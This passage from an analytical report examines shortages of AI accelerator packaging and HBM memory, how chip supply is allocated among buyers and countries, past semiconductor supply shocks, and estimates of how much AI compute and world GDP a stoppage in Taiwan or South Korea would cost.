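HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI, so accelerator companies would buy most of the supply even in a glut, and their high share doesn't prove a shortage either. Better evidence is that TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out into 2026, and that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for 2025. The AI designers' low share of logic wafers is more informative. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers together, so Nvidia could get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer companies, but it had no such group of buyers to outbid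 for packaging.

### From packaging to memory

The four companies' share of each quarter's supply shows when each part ran short:

| Quarter | CoWoS | HBM | World HBM sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% | $7.5 billion |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% | $6.5 billion |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% | $9.5 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% | $11.2 billion |

TSMC relieved the packaging shortage by adding capacity. Its packaging capacity reached 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, about five times the 2023 level. Packaging lines use less precise machines than fabs and take less time to install.

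Memory makers also doubled their HBM sales in 2025, but demand grew faster because each new accelerator needed more HBM. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a B300 has 288. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion.

Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM in late 2024, before the American export ban took effect, so the 64 percent for that period doesn't mean that a third of it was left over. After the ban, American designers could buy what Chinese companies no longer could, which partly explains why the American share jumped in early 2025. Epoch AI trusts its yearly figures more than its quarterly ones. The 97 percent is particularly uncertain because it depends on Nvidia's inventory in January 2026.

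Memory was also the largest component cost, and its share grew. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52 percent of the four designers' component spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent. Their total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, HBM's share was 48 to 56 percent in the first of those quarters and 60 to 67 percent in the last. The ranges overlap only if every cost is off in the least favorable direction at once. Even then, a rise is very likely, because the amount of memory per chip more than tripled between the H100 and the B300.

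Epoch AI estimates that all the components of an H200 cost about $3,500. HBM makes up a large share of that, but doubling its price would add only about $2,000 to a product that sells for tens of thousands. Phone makers have much less room to absorb higher memory prices, so AI companies can outbid almost anyone for memory.

### The shortage in late 2026

The shortage has since spread from HBM to all kinds of memory. HBM and ordinary DRAM use the same fab capacity, and a gigabyte of HBM takes up more of a wafer than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. As Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron shifted production to HBM, they made less memory for phones, computers and servers than they could have, and its price rose. In April, the research firm Gartner (2026) expected DRAM prices to rise 125 percent in 2026. Ordinary DRAM then became so profitable that SK Hynix moved some capacity back to it from HBM.

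In May, Epoch AI expected memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. By November, DIGITIMES was reporting that the shortage might last through 2030. Forecasts that long deserve some doubt, because a fab takes about two years to build, high prices give every memory maker a reason to build one, and the booms of 1984 and 2000 both ended in a glut. But this time, new fabs have to wait for equipment. According to a DIGITIMES headline in November, TSMC, Micron and Intel were already discussing equipment orders for 2029.

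Supplies of packaging and logic could tighten again too. Industry reports suggest that TSMC will have capacity for 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. Capacity would then have grown about 40 percent in 2026, after growing nearly 90 percent in 2025. Nvidia's move from the 5 nm family to 3 nm with Rubin brings it into more direct competition with Apple for 3 nm capacity. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Newer chips provide more computing power per package, so supplies of parts don't have to grow that fast.

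### Who is served first

Suppliers of HBM and accelerators raise prices in a shortage, but they also sell much of their output months or years in advance to customers they choose. A new buyer may therefore find none available, even if it has the money.

Customers can get priority for chips by paying early. A memory maker that builds a fab risks opening it in a slump, as Hynix learned in 2001. A customer that pays for part of the fab takes on some of this risk and gets a claim on the output. In 2026, large customers reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Chinese buyers are also paying early. DIGITIMES reported that customer prepayments to CXMT rose nearly 16-fold.

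Long contracts work similarly but require less cash upfront. The buyer promises to take a set volume over several years, and the supplier reserves capacity for it. The buyer has to be large enough for the promise to be credible, and it loses a lot of money if demand falls. Nvidia can also afford to hold more stock than a small accelerator company could. Its inventories stood at $21.4 billion in January 2026, including $3.8 billion of materials that Epoch AI thinks were largely HBM.

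Memory makers prefer customers that will order again in the next slump. Existing customers also have an advantage because each accelerator needs months of joint testing before it can use a new type of HBM. Nvidia can't neglect its top four or five customers, which brought in about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own accelerators, which gives Nvidia a reason to save some chips for smaller cloud companies that have no alternative. It invested in one of them, CoreWeave, in 2023.

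Google also gets AI chips by designing its own. Shipments of its TPUs through Broadcom rose by about 65 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to roughly 800,000. These chips need the same packaging and HBM as Nvidia's, so Google and Broadcom must have reserved both well in advance.

Governments now also influence who gets the chips. Epoch AI notes that under the American rule on H200 exports, an applicant for a license must show that the sale will not reduce the capacity available to customers in the United States. Taken literally, this condition is hard to meet while HBM is sold out, because American customers could have used the memory that goes into each H200 for China.

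*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cycle in which companies that can reserve capacity years ahead build better AI models, attract more customers, and use the revenue to reserve more. The article reviews other research and doesn't measure the effect. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. This increase is consistent with the cycle, but it would also have resulted if these five companies had been the most willing to spend.

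### How prices moved the shares of sales

The boom first raised the American share of chip sales. Companies headquartered in the United States sold $425 billion of chips in 2025, or 53.4 percent of the world market, their highest share since 1984, according to LaRocca. Much of this came from Nvidia, whose accelerators sell for many times the cost of their parts.

In 2026 the boom moved to memory. WSTS raised its forecast for the year again and again:

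| Date of forecast | World chip sales in 2026 | Growth in memory sales |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $975 billion | over 30% |
| June 2026 | $1,511 billion | 250% |
| August 2026 | $1,655 billion | 302% |
| December 2026 | $1,803 billion | 345% |

The first row is from WSTS (2025) and the August update from WSTS (2026). The forecast nearly doubled in a year, but sales in the first three quarters already make up most of the latest figure. Sales were $702 billion in the first half of the year, according to *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026), and $517.7 billion in the third quarter, according to *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026). To reach the forecast, fourth-quarter sales would have to be about $583 billion, 13 percent more than in the third quarter. Third-quarter sales were 24 percent higher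 than second-quarter sales.

Memory's share of total sales rises from 29 percent in 2025 ($230 billion of $796 billion) to 57 percent in 2026 ($1,020 billion of $1,803 billion). Memory accounts for almost four-fifths of the growth in sales in 2026. Sales of everything else rise by a little under 40 percent.

The forecast implies 4.4 times as much memory revenue as in 2025. Even if memory makers produced 25 percent more, the average price would have to be about 3.6 times as high, allowing for some shift toward more expensive products. In April, Gartner expected DRAM prices to rise much less, by 125 percent, to 2.25 times their earlier level.

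WSTS doesn't forecast sales by the seller's headquarters, but a simple calculation gives an idea of the effect on each country. A country's share of all sales is

$$s = m\,w + n\,(1-w)$$

where m is its companies' share of memory sales, n is their share of other chip sales, and w is memory's part of the market. Suppose that South Korean companies make 60 percent of memory sales and American companies 25 percent. The values of n then follow from the American share in 2025 and the Korean share in 2024. If m and n stay the same in 2026, only w changes.

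| Companies based in | Share of memory sales (assumed) | Share of other chip sales | Share of all sales, 2025 | Share of all sales, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 65% | 53% | 42% |
| South Korea | 60% | 7% | 22% | 37% |

The American share of chip sales would fall by 11 percentage points, from 53 to 42 percent, in the best year American chip companies have ever had. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If Korean companies had 70 percent of memory sales and American companies 20 percent, each country would have about 40 or 41 percent of total sales. If strong sales at Nvidia raised the American share of non-memory sales to 70 percent, the American share of the total would be about 45 percent. To keep 53 percent of the total, American companies would need 90 percent of non-memory sales.

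A fall in memory prices would reverse the shift just as quickly. The shift also appears in trade figures. In the first two months of 2026, AI-related exports grew by 105 percent in South Korea and 62 percent in Taiwan compared with a year earlier, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. South Korea sells memory, the part whose price was rising fastest, while Taiwan packages the accelerators.

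The shares move the other way when counted by the buyer's region. In WSTS' June forecast, the Americas' share of purchases rises from 32 percent in 2025 to 36 percent in 2026. Europe's share falls from 6.9 to 5.7 percent and Japan's from 5.6 to 3.8 percent, although both regions' purchases grow in dollar terms.

### Where the accelerators are

The *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), from the European Policy Innovation Council and IDEAS Research Institute, compares countries' AI capabilities. The table sets the tracker's figures for installed AI compute beside SIA's figures for shares of sales and capacity.

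| Region | Installed AI compute, 2026 | Chip sales by seller's headquarters, 2024 | Wafer capacity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 50.4% | 10% |
| China | 9.9% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Europe | 5.1% (EU only) | 9.2% | 8% |
| Japan | 1.6% | 8.2% | 17% |
| South Korea | 0.4% | 21.1% | 17% |

Companies based in South Korea sell about four-fifths of the world's HBM, but the country has only 0.4 percent of the computing power that uses it. The tracker has no separate figure for Taiwan, which is included in the 9.6 percent held by all places other than the listed countries, the United Kingdom and Singapore.

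The American and Chinese shares match those in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which come from customs records and, for China, domestic production, so the two sets of figures are probably not independent. Earlier studies instead listed known data centers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the American share of advanced AI clusters at almost three-quarters in May 2025. The two methods give nearly the same share for the United States.

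China's computing capacity is harder to count because its companies disclose little about their data centers. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the known Chinese clusters as a lower bound. Customs records also disagree. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Still, 9.9 percent of the world total is about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, close to the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's two estimates gave.

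Counts of data centers are less useful, because a small server hall counts the same as a campus with hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

### Owners, hosts and users

The country that hosts an accelerator may not be home to the company that owns it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the two for 47 countries and territories. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those is in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four positions, while Vietnamese companies hold one. According to the report, neither location nor ownership by itself gives a government control. A data center that Microsoft runs in Ireland counts toward Europe's 5.1 percent, but an American company decides who may use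 it.

Users are a third group. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | AI compute in use (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
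| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million |

Together they used about 6 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the world. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among its researchers, products and cloud customers.

For the past few years, the leading developers have expanded their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI points out that this can't go on for long. Once a few developers use most of the compute, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production, and the packaging and memory shortages would slow them directly.

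### Europe's gigafactories

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of AI compute at roughly 5 percent, down from the 6 to 7 percent that analysts reported for early 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined seem to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories". These would be data centers, not chip plants, each with about 100,000 advanced accelerators for training large models. By June, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries.

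If all five gigafactories used Nvidia's B300, they would add about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. The EU now has about 1.4 million, so the plan would nearly double its computing power. But Nvidia alone will make about 23 million in 2026. To keep a 5 percent share of that output, Europe would have to install about 1.2 million in a single year, as many as all five gigafactories would add, and production is still growing.

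The money is also tight. The €20 billion comes to €40,000 for each of 500,000 accelerators, and it has to cover buildings, cooling and networks too unless private investors add a lot more. OpenAI alone has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The gigafactories would also have to get their accelerators from suppliers that have sold out. They may still be justified, even if Europe's share keeps falling, because they would give European researchers and companies accelerators that no American cloud company controls.

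### Factories, capital, electricity and clouds

In normal times, where chips are made has little effect on who gets them. Accelerators are light and valuable, so shipping adds almost nothing to their cost, and TSMC and SK Hynix sell to whoever pays best. The United States has most of the world's AI compute but almost none of its HBM or CoWoS production. South Korea earns a great deal of revenue from memory but has few accelerators.

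Capital explains much more of Europe's gap with the United States. The EU has 12 gigawatts of data center capacity, about 31 percent of the American 39, but only 7 percent as much AI compute. Europe evidently has buildings and power for servers but has installed few accelerators. Relative to GDP, its private investment in AI is similarly low, at about 5 percent of the American level. The compute and investment figures overlap, because some of that investment pays for accelerators, but both suggest that Europe lacks money more than sites. LaRocca reports that chips account for over half of the capital cost of an AI data center, so a country can't make up for scarce capital with cheap land.

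The price of electricity has a fairly small effect on the total cost of buying and running an accelerator. OpenAI's reported figures work out to about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one for a year costs about $770. Doubling the price of electricity would add another $770 a year to the cost of an accelerator bought for tens of thousands of dollars.

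An accelerator is useless without a grid connection. Marciniak cites Ireland, where regulators adopted a new policy for connecting data centers because demand was growing so fast. The Carnegie Endowment warns that grid capacity, permits and local opposition are becoming tighter constraints in the United States too, while Gulf states offer both energy and capital to attract developers. Such offers can change where new data centers are built, but as long as HBM is sold out, a new power station in one country mostly draws accelerators away from another.

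A company in Poland can rent accelerators in Virginia within minutes, so a low national share of AI compute doesn't by itself keep anyone from using AI. But the company that owns the cloud sets the prices, chooses whom to serve when capacity runs short, and can suspend an account. Marciniak argues that moving to a competitor is expensive once a customer has adapted its data, software and staff to one provider, and several AI models that look like alternatives may run on the same cloud.

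## Supply shocks so far, and what a stoppage in Taiwan would do to AI compute

Where chips are made matters much more when a factory, a border or a shipping route closes. Chipmakers in South Korea and Taiwan have been through four such shocks since 2019 and lost very little output.

| Event | Supply affected | Duration | Lost chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's export controls, 2019 | three chemicals for South Korea | until 2023, worst in the first months | none known |
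| War in Ukraine, 2022 | about half of the world's chip-grade neon | from March 2022 | none known |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | fabs of TSMC and others | up to three days at TSMC | small, mostly made up within the quarter |
| Gulf war, 2026 | about 30 percent of the world's helium and a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas (LNG) | since March 2026 | none known |

### Japanese chemicals and Ukrainian neon

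In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate license for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning; some kinds of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for lithography; and a plastic film for displays. Japan cited security, but the two countries were also arguing over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work during the Second World War.

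Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running on stockpiles while they looked for other suppliers. Korean companies learned to purify hydrogen fluoride well enough for chips, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020. Photoresist for EUV lithography was much harder to replace, but South Korea never had to do without it for long, because Japan approved the first shipment after about a month and Samsung could also buy some from a Japanese company's plant in Belgium. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023.

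Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers used in older lithography machines. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, and both stopped after Russia invaded in February 2022. Prices rose severalfold. They had also jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and chipmakers had responded by holding larger stocks and using less neon. Steel mills with large air separation plants can collect neon, so China and South Korea were able to expand production. By October 2022, SK Hynix was getting 40 percent of its neon from Korean suppliers.

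### The earthquake of April 2024

A magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, struck on April 3, 2024. TSMC evacuated some fabs and scrapped some wafers. More than 70 percent of its machines were running again within ten hours, and all of them were by the end of the third day. No EUV machines were damaged. TSMC put its loss at about NT$3 billion after insurance, less than half a percent of that quarter's revenue.

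Distance helped, because the epicenter was on the east coast and TSMC's fabs are in the west. In January 2025, a much weaker earthquake near the company's fabs in Tainan cost it NT$5.3 billion. Power cuts can do more damage than the shaking. After the 1999 earthquake, fabs in Hsinchu lacked normal power for days.

### Helium from Qatar

Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers. Helium comes mainly from natural gas processing, so Qatar's supply depends on its gas plants at Ras Laffan. QatarEnergy stopped production there on March 2, 2026 after Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* reported that another strike later that month damaged helium lines that could take years to rebuild.

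Taiwan relied on Qatar for nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Helium is difficult to stockpile because the liquid gradually warms and boils off. The consultant Richard Brook estimated that chipmakers can store only about six weeks' worth, 3DTested reports.

Nine months later, there is no sign of lost production. TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on chip sales or output after ten weeks. TSMC's revenue rose 12 percent from the first quarter to the second. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plant closing.

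Helium stocks covered the first weeks. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) expected those weeks to be the hardest because suppliers had to move their special containers to new routes. Other producers then took over, and by July the United States was the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026).

Chipmakers could also outbid other helium users. Qatar produced 63 million cubic meters in 2025, a third of the world's helium, according to *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026). Other countries produced about 127 million. If chipmaking uses a quarter of the world's helium, as common estimates suggest, it needs about 48 million cubic meters a year, less than half of what those other countries produced. Most of the shortage therefore fell on buyers who were unwilling or unable to pay as much.

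The extra cost has been small. The Japanese gas company Nippon Sanso raised its helium prices by more than 30 percent (Chiang 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, GlobalFoundries expected to lose about half a percentage point of its margin each quarter, or about $5 for every $1,000 of sales.

Governments made the helium shortage worse by protecting their own users. Russia restricted helium exports in April (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026), and China temporarily banned them on July 10 (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, 2026). The United States had sold its federal helium reserve in 2024.

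The supply problem will last longer than the fighting. Qatar expects to restart two damaged LNG production lines only in mid to late 2029, though it plans to open the first of several new lines in the first half of 2027, according to Arab News' *Qatar to begin LNG production from North Field East expansion* (2026).

### Taiwan's gas supply

The war also threatened the electricity supply to Taiwan's fabs. LNG provided 48 percent of the island's power in 2025, and Qatar supplied about a third of that LNG, so roughly 16 percent of Taiwan's electricity depended on Qatar (Simorre, 2026, *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*).

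Taiwan quickly found replacements for 22 Qatari shipments due in March and April (Taipei Times, 2026). It also burned more coal (Ong, *Taiwan Pivots to Coal Power as War Disrupts Global LNG Market*, 2026). By May the government had secured enough gas through September and reported no power shortages since the war began (Energy Connects, *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September*, 2026). Taiwan was likely to spend billions of dollars more on oil and gas.

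This offers only limited reassurance about a blockade, because the replacement gas also came by sea. Taiwan keeps about 11 days of gas in reserve, much less than Japan or South Korea, according to the Atlantic Council. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* reports that Taiwan has about 40 days of coal. The government could give fabs priority over other users, but TSMC alone uses nearly a tenth of the island's electricity. An undamaged fab might therefore have to stop within weeks.

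Producers in several countries sell commodities such as helium, neon and LNG, but an accelerator's processor is made to one company's design on one foundry's process. Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers hurt customers most when the input was specific and hard to replace. So the mild shocks since 2019 are poor evidence of what would happen if TSMC itself stopped production.

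### What a blockade or war would cost

The best-known estimates of the economic impact of a stoppage in Taiwan range from about $500 billion to more than $10 trillion. In a 2021 study, SIA and BCG estimated that electronics makers would lose about $490 billion in revenue if Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions and other responses.

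Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world GDP (The Day, *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*). It estimated that a blockade would cost $5 trillion, or 5 percent (MUFG, *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait*, 2024).

Insurance Journal (2026) published Bloomberg's update in February 2026. It puts the cost of a war between the United States and China at $10.6 trillion in the first year. The table shows its estimated losses of GDP:

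| Economy | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% (assumed) |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| European Union | not given | 10.9% |
| Japan | not given | 14.7% |
| South Korea | not given | 23% |

Both scenarios last a year. Bloomberg considers both unlikely for now and expects that a real blockade would end much sooner. It assumes that losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. Production of goods that need these chips then falls about as much as the chip supply, by 60 percent for advanced electronics and 30 percent for cars and other products.

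The war scenario adds a Chinese halt to chip exports, damaged shipping, and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging. Production outside China falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for other goods. All trade between the United States and China stops, and American allies and China put 50 percent tariffs on each other's goods. Financial markets suffer a shock like the one from Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

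The estimates differ mainly because they count different losses. According to Bloomberg, industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion of value a year. Even if all of them lost 75 percent of their output, the direct loss would be about $4.5 trillion, less than half the war estimate. The rest of that estimate comes from losses at their suppliers, lost trade and falling markets. SIA and BCG counted only the lost sales of electronics makers, using data from before the AI boom.

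Bloomberg assumes that production falls in proportion to chip supply. The fall could be smaller, because companies can use up stocks or redesign products. It could also be larger, as when German car production fell by a third between 2019 and 2021 even though the world was making more chips. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost more than 15 percent of world GDP if every industry that needs chips stopped completely.

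The 62 percent figure is also too low for accelerators because it covers all cutting-edge logic, including Intel's processors. The leading accelerators depend on TSMC for their processors and most of their packaging. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) repeats the earlier $10.6 trillion estimate.

### How much AI compute would be missing

Existing accelerators would keep running if Taiwan stopped exporting chips, but the world's stock would almost stop growing. If the stock normally grows by a factor of g each year, a year without new chips would leave it at 1/g of what it would otherwise have been, or 50 percent if g is 2 and 33 percent if g is 3.

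Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total of all chips sold so far grows by the same factor. As a check, if Stanford HAI's figure of 17.1 million H100 equivalents describes the end of 2025, Nvidia's expected output of 23 million in 2026 would multiply that stock by 2.3, before counting other companies' chips. At a growth factor of 2.5, a year without new chips would leave the world with 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had.

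Growth in AI compute may slow. TSMC expects its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by 55 to 60 percent a year through 2029, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. If each dollar also bought 30 percent more computing power every year, the annual growth factor, g, would be about 2.

Some accelerators would still come from elsewhere. If factories that don't need Taiwan can make a share q of the normal additions, the stock after a year, relative to what it would have been, is

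$$R = \frac{1 + q\,(g-1)}{g}$$

For now, q is probably around 5 percent. Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and Samsung and Intel could make a few accelerators. The Arizona fab adds little until someone can package its processors outside Taiwan. With q at 5 percent and g at 2.5, R is 43 percent.

Chips that had already left Taiwan would also keep arriving at data centers. Suppose these deliveries let the stock of accelerators grow normally for two months. Some older accelerators would break during that time, and their spare parts come from the same factories. In 2024, Meta reported roughly 200 failures of GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. That is a failure rate of about 8 percent a year, but technicians can repair some of the failed GPUs, so the table assumes a permanent loss of 5 percent a year.

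| Yearly growth factor | Simple estimate (1/g) | After one year, with corrections | Lowest point, about five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 42% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 47% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 41% | 27% |

The last column is lower because accelerators don't ship as soon as production restarts. A new wafer spends about three months in the fab, and the finished accelerator ships about ten weeks after that. Chips already on their way therefore delay the shortage more than they reduce it. Half-finished wafers that survived the stoppage could save some time, but many would probably spoil while waiting between steps.

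These figures apply only if the fabs are undamaged and return to full production at once. Bloomberg thinks restarting exports after a blockade could take months. If a war destroyed the fabs, replacing Taiwan's foundry capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion, according to a 2021 estimate by SIA and BCG. The $350 billion is nearly six times what TSMC plans to invest worldwide in 2026. Three years looks optimistic, since TSMC's first Arizona fab took four and a half.

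### Who would lose most

Nvidia, AMD and other accelerator companies would run out of products within months. Their customers would keep the data centers they have, so each customer's loss would depend on how fast it had planned to grow. According to OpenAI's figures, its computing capacity, measured in gigawatts of electric power, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. After a year without new chips, a company that had planned to triple its capacity would have a third of what it had planned, while one that had planned to grow by 20 percent would have 83 percent.

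New companies and countries with few accelerators would be worse off than these percentages suggest, because they would have to rent accelerators from those who already own them. Europe's planned gigafactories, for example, might open without chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, would lose their planned growth but could charge higher rents or keep more chips for their own models. People who already use AI would still have it, probably at higher prices or with tighter limits.

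China would lose fewer accelerators than the United States because Huawei no longer depends on TSMC. If Huawei were the only company adding chips for a year, China's share of world AI compute would rise from about 10 to 13 percent. The United States would stay far ahead, but its lead would stop growing. This small gain is uncertain, because sanctions could cut SMIC off from the foreign parts and materials it still needs, and Huawei is running out of foreign HBM.

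### Losing South Korea's memory instead

A stoppage in South Korea would be almost as bad for AI compute at first. SK Hynix and Samsung earn about 82 percent of HBM revenue and make most of their HBM there. If only Micron's 18 percent remained, R would be 51 percent at a growth factor of 2.5, compared with 43 percent for the loss of Taiwan. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of materials in January 2026, probably mostly HBM, which would have covered only about eight weeks of its 2025 memory purchases.

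However, accelerator companies would have more ways to adapt to a shortage of memory than to a shortage of processors, which spare memory can't replace. They could put less HBM on each processor, or use slower memory, as Huawei already does. If they halved the memory per accelerator, the same supply of HBM would equip twice as many accelerators, and R would rise to 62 percent. These accelerators would still work, but they would be worse at running large models.

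Losing South Korean production would harm other electronics more than its effect on accelerators suggests, because Korean companies also make most of the world's ordinary memory, which every phone, computer and server needs. Losing Taiwanese production would also reduce HBM supply, because SK Hynix and Micron both rely on factories in Taiwan.

### The silicon shield

Some people think that other countries' dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island. The journalist Craig Addison called this the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in 2021, when she was Taiwan's president. On this view, China would hesitate to attack because its own factories need Taiwanese chips, and the United States would defend Taiwan because American companies need them even more.

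China also couldn't expect to capture a working chip industry. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, had proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy the fabs itself if China invaded. Carrying out that threat would deprive China of little, because the fabs would be nearly useless to it without foreign parts and engineers.

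Bloomberg's estimates give the silicon shield some support, since an 11 percent fall in GDP would badly hurt China. But much of that fall comes from lost trade, which would happen in a war even if Taiwan made no chips. China also did not invade in 1996, when TSMC was nine years old and had many competitors, and American military strength explains that more simply than the shield does.

Economic losses may also deter China's leaders less than proponents of the "silicon shield" expect. Bloomberg argues that they might attack despite the risks if they thought Taiwan was about to become independent, because the Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to unification. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was the largest buyer of its gas.

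Export controls have weakened the shield too. The more the United States keeps advanced chips from China, the less China loses if TSMC stops making them. In AI, a stoppage would hurt American companies much more than Chinese ones, which could make the fabs a reason to attack or blockade Taiwan. But China would still lose the many Taiwanese chips it can buy, so the overall effect is less clear.

American dependence on Taiwan's chips could also make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan, the opposite of what Taiwan hopes. A war would probably stop the fabs whoever won, since many military targets are close to them. An American president who cared mainly about chips might therefore press Taiwan to make concessions rather than defend it.

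### Does production abroad weaken the shield?

In 2025, opposition politicians in Taiwan criticized TSMC's expansion in Arizona because they feared that the United States would have less reason to defend the island once it could make its own chips. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued the reverse that September, saying that the United States could hardly protect Taiwan if it depended on the island for nearly all of its chips. He wanted the United States to make half of the chips it needs, but Taiwan's government rejected an even split.

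If plants outside Taiwan could make 30 percent of the world's new accelerators, the formula for R gives roughly 58 percent, meaning that a one-year stoppage would leave the world with that share of the compute it would otherwise have had, up from 43 percent today. If they could make 40 percent, R would be roughly 64 percent. The United States would therefore still have a strong interest in Taiwan's fabs even if the expansion abroad went well. Reaching 30 percent would require much more packaging outside Taiwan as well as more logic fabs.

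TSMC is also still expanding in Taiwan. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the island's exports grew by 44.2 percent in the first eight months of 2026, and that computers and other data-processing machines made up a third of them. *Taiwan tech sector should shift to 'made with Taiwan' model* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that some Taiwanese industry leaders nevertheless want to move away from concentrating production at home, citing AI demand and geopolitical pressure.

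If the silicon shield works mainly because the United States could not tolerate a stoppage, each chip plant built outside Taiwan weakens it slightly. But those plants reduce the damage if deterrence fails, and Taiwan's security also depends on weapons, alliances and whether a blockade could succeed. Larger gas and coal reserves would help Taiwan withstand a blockade without moving any fabs. Taiwan will raise its minimum gas reserve from 11 to 14 days in 2027, which is still very little for an island that imports about 96 percent of its energy.
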